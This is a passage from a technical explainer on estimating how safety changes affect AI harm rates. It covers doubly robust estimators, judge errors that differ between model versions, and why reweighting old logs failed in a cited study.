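**Agreement between estimators.** Robins and colleagues suggest fitting many selection models and many outcome models and computing a doubly robust estimate for every pair. If one of the selection models is right, all the estimates that use it should agree, apart from chance, whichever outcome model they use. The same holds for a right outcome model across the selection models. The two-judge example has no selection model to vary, but comparing different estimators is still informative. "Additive harm" in the table is the original version, where harm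 depended only on A's flag:

| Expected estimate | Additive harm | Harm concentrated where both judges flag |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood, two flags | 22% | 7.1% |
| Chan's regression, two flags | 22% | −6.25% |
| Empirical likelihood, flags and their product | 22% | 16.25% |
| True rate | 22% | 16.25% |

The estimates agree when a linear combination of the flags is right and differ widely when none is. With only 100 labels, though, chance alone could produce differences of several points. Robins and colleagues warn that a wrong model can pass such a test because its estimates are noisy. When the weights vary greatly, they advise either not estimating the average or reporting how much the estimate changes with the choice of models.

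An evaluator can set aside some labels, fit the outcome model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the labels set aside for each pattern of flags. In the two-judge example, a linear regression predicts 50% harm where both judges flag and −25% where neither does, but the labeled rates are about 80% and 5%. Kang and Schafer's *Rejoinder* recommends plotting the residuals against the fitted selection probabilities, because errors matter most for kinds of output that are rarely labeled. In the reversed simulation, this plot showed that the regression's predictions were too high at both the lowest and highest fitted probabilities. Adding four terms based on those probabilities reduced its root mean squared error from 5.2 to 2.8, lower than that of any doubly robust estimator Robins and colleagues had reported for that simulation.

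Held-out labels from the same unrepresentative sample can make a wrong model look correct. In the role-play example, an evaluator who had only judge A's flag and no record of which outputs were role-play would find about 25% harm among the unflagged held-out labels, as the model predicts. Empirical likelihood and regression would also give the same estimate, 28.2%. But if people labelled 100 new outputs drawn at random, they would find about nine harmful ones instead of the 28 that the estimate implies.

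## Can the same methods show whether a safety change reduced harm?

A developer who retrains a model or adds a filter wants to know how much the harm rate changed. Statisticians describe such a change with potential outcomes. Each prompt has two labels: Y(1), which a rater would give the new version's answer, and Y(0), which the rater would give the old version's. The average treatment effect is

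δ = θ₁ − θ₀

where θ₁ and θ₀ are the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) over the same prompts. A negative δ means that the change reduced harm.

In live traffic only one version answers each prompt, so at least one of the two labels is always missing. Naik, McCoy and Graham (2016) point out in *Multiply robust dose-response estimation for multivalued causal inference problems* that causal inference treats the unseen outcome as missing data. The evaluator can therefore estimate θ₁ and θ₀ with the methods for a single rate and take the difference.

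Unlike a clinician comparing treatments, an evaluator can run both versions of a model on the same prompts. Suppose the old version's answers are harmful on 5% of prompts and the new version's on 4%, with both harmful on 3%. If people label both answers to 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 percentage points. With separate samples of 500 prompts for each version, it is 1.3 points. But rerunning stored prompts doesn't show how users react. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, so the version affects later prompts. To measure the effect in real use, the developer would have to randomly assign whole conversations or users to a version.

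### Which version answered, and which answers people labelled

In a live comparison, each prompt is answered by only one version, and people label only some of the answers. The two kinds of missing data have separate selection probabilities. Let T be 1 if the new version answered and 0 if the old one did, and let V be what is known about the prompt beforehand. The new version answers with probability e(V), and a person labels an answer from version t with probability πₜ(X), where X includes V, the answer's characteristics and the judges' scores.

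| Source of data | Probability of each version | Probability of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions run on every prompt, random labels | Not needed | Known |
| Randomised live test, random labels | Known | Known |
| Randomised live test, user reports | Known | Must be modelled |
| Logs from a gradual release, random labels | Must be modelled | Known |
| Logs from a gradual release, user reports | Must be modelled | Must be modelled |

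Labelling a random sample of conversations does not remove the bias that arises when conversations are not randomly assigned to the old and new versions. Suppose half of all conversations come from businesses, where 1% of answers are harmful under either version, and half from consumers, where 5% are. The developer gives the new version to 90% of business conversations and 10% of consumer ones. The harm rate is then 1.4% for the new version and 4.6% for the old one, although the change had no effect. A random sample of labels would estimate both rates correctly, but the evaluator would wrongly attribute the 3.2-point difference to the change.

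Weighting by 1/e(V) removes this error if the logs record the type of customer. If the developer had given the new version only to businesses, positivity would fail and no weighting could remove the error. Xia and Qiu assume positivity by requiring the probability of treatment to stay at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1.

Logs may also omit a factor that affected which conversations received the treatment. *RAW* (2026) estimates an effect of refusals from logged conversations, so it has to model the probability of the "treatment", a refusal. The paper checks whether refused and answered conversations overlap in that probability, and calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence refusal to undermine the result. The judge that decides what counts as a refusal can also introduce error. For one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations, switching to a different classifier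 reduced the number labelled as refusals from 978 to 339.

### The doubly robust effect estimator

Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, derive an estimator that handles both kinds of missing data. For the new version it is

θ̂₁ = (1/N) Σ { μ̂₁(V) + (T/ê(V)) [m̂₁(X) − μ̂₁(V)] + (TR/(ê(V)π̂₁(X))) [Y − m̂₁(X)] }

The first term predicts the label from the prompt alone, because the judges cannot score an answer that the new version never gave. Where the new version did answer, the second term replaces that prediction with a better one, m̂₁(X), which can use the judges' scores. The third term uses human labels to correct m̂₁. If the new version had a 50% chance of answering and its answer then had a 10% chance of being labelled by a person, each label's residual gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20.

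The estimate for the old version replaces T with 1 − T and ê with 1 − ê, and uses that version's own models. Subtracting it from the new version's estimate gives δ̂ = θ̂₁ − θ̂₀.

For each version, the estimator is consistent if at least one of ê and μ̂ₜ is correct and at least one of π̂ₜ and m̂ₜ is correct. A randomised test with randomly drawn labels meets both conditions by design, even if the judges are inaccurate. If both versions answer every prompt, the terms with μ̂ₜ cancel, and the estimator for each version reduces to the doubly robust formula for a single rate.

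Judges' scores add precision only where human labels are missing. Kallus and Mao show that the gain grows with the label variance that the scores explain and the prompt does not, multiplied by (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of answers that people label. That factor is 99 when people label 1% of answers and 1 when they label half.

### Where several candidates enter

Naik and colleagues apply Han and Wang's weights to each treatment separately. The evaluator weights the new version's answers so that each candidate's weighted average over them matches that candidate's unweighted average over all N prompts, including those the old version answered. The evaluator then does the same for the old version and takes the difference between the two versions' weighted averages.

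Tan and colleagues extend the approach to randomised trials in which some outcomes are missing. They fit separate weights in each arm, and their doubly robust result requires a correct selection or outcome model in each arm. With several candidate models, an evaluator needs at least one correct candidate for the old version and one for the new. Even if a judge is right about the old version's answers, the estimate for the new version can still be wrong.

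Judges also complicate the matching, because they can score only the answers that a version gave. In a randomised test, random assignment makes each version's prompts representative, so the evaluator can match a judge's average over the labelled answers to its average over all answers from the same version. With logged data, the evaluator must first weight the answers to represent all prompts.

Flexible candidate models make a valid confidence interval harder to obtain. Rostami and Saarela (2023) show in *Multiply Robust Estimator Circumvents Hyperparameter Tuning of Neural Network Models* that a multiply robust effect estimate converges at the rate of the fastest consistent candidate. The usual interval needs a candidate whose error shrinks like 1/√N, but the error of a neural network typically shrinks only like about 1/N^(1/4). With 10,000 prompts, 1/√N is 0.01 and 1/N^(1/4) is 0.1. An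 ordinary doubly robust estimator can tolerate the slower rate if both of its models are consistent, but the evaluator has to choose the right pair.

### Judge errors do not always cancel

It is tempting to assume that a judge's errors matter less in a comparison because they affect both versions. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful under each version and the judge catches 90% of them under each. Its specificity is 97% on the old version and 93% on the new one. The judge then flags

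- old version: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.4%
- new version: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.07 = 11.2%

and the change seems to have added 3.8 points of harm. A safety change could easily cause such a difference. The judge that Lin and colleagues tested wrongly flagged refusals that went on to discuss the dangerous topic, so training a model to explain its refusals could make it look more harmful.

Labels from the old version alone do not solve the problem, whichever correction the evaluator uses:

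| Correction, using many labels from the old version | Old version | New version | False gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 11.2% | 3.8 |
| PPI | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.8 |
| Recalibrated judge | 5.0% | 7.3% | 2.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% | 9.4% | 4.4 |

If each version had 500 random labels and its own recalibrated judge, the estimated gap would centre on zero, with a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. That is precise enough to rule out a 3.8-point increase, but not to detect a small improvement. We would need about 3,900 labels from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%.

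Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the general formula. In terms of harm, it is

reported difference = Youden's index × δ + θ₁ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ₁) × (change in specificity)

where Youden's index is the judge's index on the old version. If the judge's error rates do not change, only the first term remains, so the reported difference has the right sign but is too small. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, changes in specificity matter most when harm is rare, but sensitivity matters more when the outcome is common. In Schultzberg's example, where 65% of the new version's answers are good, a three-point fall in the judge's sensitivity to good answers turns a real improvement of 2.0 points into an apparent decline of 0.25.

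Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found this kind of distortion when comparing prompts. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer recorded whether each answer made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time, but its false-flag rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt conditions. With only 48 answers per condition, a joint test could not rule out equal rates. Crayton then compared two follow-up prompts on 300 matched pairs of model and question. Under the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. Under the reference rater's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons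 had the same direction under both sets of labels. The reference raters were also language models, so the study shows that a scorer's errors can differ between conditions, but not how large the differences would be against human labels.

Finding no significant difference in judge error rates between versions may give false reassurance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares two models whose accuracy on maths questions differed by 0.3 points. The judges' Youden indices did not differ significantly between the models, but applying one model's error rates to both produced false gaps of 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model was off by about one point. On biology questions, where the judges were very poor, PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, even with separate labels.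 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring error for each pair of model and judge.

Reusing a recalibrated judge can also hide part of a real improvement, because the recalibration depends on the harm rate. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and 95%, and a safety change cuts the harm rate from 5% to 2%. The old recalibration gives an estimate of 3.8% for the new rate, so the estimated fall is 1.2 points instead of 3.

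### What *Causal Judge Evaluation* found

Landesberg and Narayan built a method for comparing systems with a cheap judge and a small set of trusted labels. It recalibrates the judge with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the judge's scores to the labels. Because judges often favour long answers, a two-stage version first predicts the label from the judge's score and the response's length. It then ranks the responses by that prediction and fits the step function to the ranks instead of the scores.

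The comparison covered three kinds of estimator. The direct method generates new responses from each system and averages their recalibrated scores. Importance weighting reuses old responses and multiplies each score by the new system's probability of producing that exact text, divided by the old system's probability. The doubly robust method combines the two.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, a copy with a different random seed, a version with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful system. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5's quality scores served as the trusted labels. Landesberg and Narayan varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the labelled share from 5% to 100%, with 50 runs of each combination. The table shows how often each method put a pair of systems in the right order:

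| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| New responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% |
| New responses, two-stage recalibration | 94.4% |
| Old responses, raw weights | 38.3% |
| Old responses, stabilised weights | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights and two-stage recalibration | 94.1% |

Recalibration mattered more for the size of the scores than for the ranking. With the unhelpful system excluded, recalibration cut the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals from raw scores never contained the reference value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the recalibration contained it about 95% of the time. With labels for 5% of about 5,000 prompts, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling every response.

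That price covers about 250 labels shared by all five systems, so it assumes that the recalibration works for every system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking this by running the residual test described earlier on 50 to 200 labels from each new system. The test detected the unhelpful system's error of 0.31, but errors in harm rates are much smaller. In the example where specificity fell from 97% to 93%, the recalibrated judge overstates the new version's harm rate by 2.3 percentage points, and a test with 200 labels would detect this only about 40% of the time. It is safer to add the average residual to each version's estimate whether or not the test finds a problem.

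### Why reweighting old logs failed

Importance weighting was less accurate than guessing at ordering pairs of systems, partly because the computed probabilities of the responses were unreliable. For the copy of Llama 3.3 70B, every old response should have had a weight of 1, so the effective sample size should have equaled the actual sample size, but it was only 26% of it. For the other three systems, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual one because a few responses had nearly all the weight.

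Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights by fitting two sets, one that never falls as the judge's score rises and one that never rises, and combining them. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, but the rankings stayed poor. A high effective sample size means the weights are nearly equal, so they hardly change the average. At 95%, reweighting can shift the average by at most 0.23 standard deviations of the scores, so the estimate for a new system stays close to the old system's average.

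The old logs contained too few responses typical of the new systems, so better probabilities would not have solved the problem. Landesberg and Narayan defined a region that holds 90% of each new system's typical responses. For every new system except the copy, only 19% to 49% of the old system's responses fell in that region. Adding old logs to new responses therefore did not improve the estimates, and the direct method was slightly more accurate than the doubly robust one. If a safety change replaces harmful answers with refusals, the old logs may contain hardly any of the refusals the evaluator needs to assess.

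### Less harm in testing and less harm in use

Even a correct estimate of how a safety change affects the harm rate on test prompts may not predict its effect in actual use. Kallus and Mao give the example of three heart drugs that US regulators approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. In later trials, the drugs increased deaths.

Schultzberg suggests checking whether the effects of past changes in testing predicted their effects in use. As an illustration, he took 183 headline changes from the website Upworthy, asked a language model how clearly each headline described its article, and compared the differences in clarity with the differences in readers' clicks. After a correction for sampling noise, the effect on clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. This shows that a precise score can be a poor predictor of the outcome that matters. It does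 not show that harm tests predict poorly, because clarity and clicks are different goals.

A developer who releases changes based on test results alone stops collecting the data that would reveal a failure. Schultzberg recommends running a live randomised test on a random share of the changes that pass.
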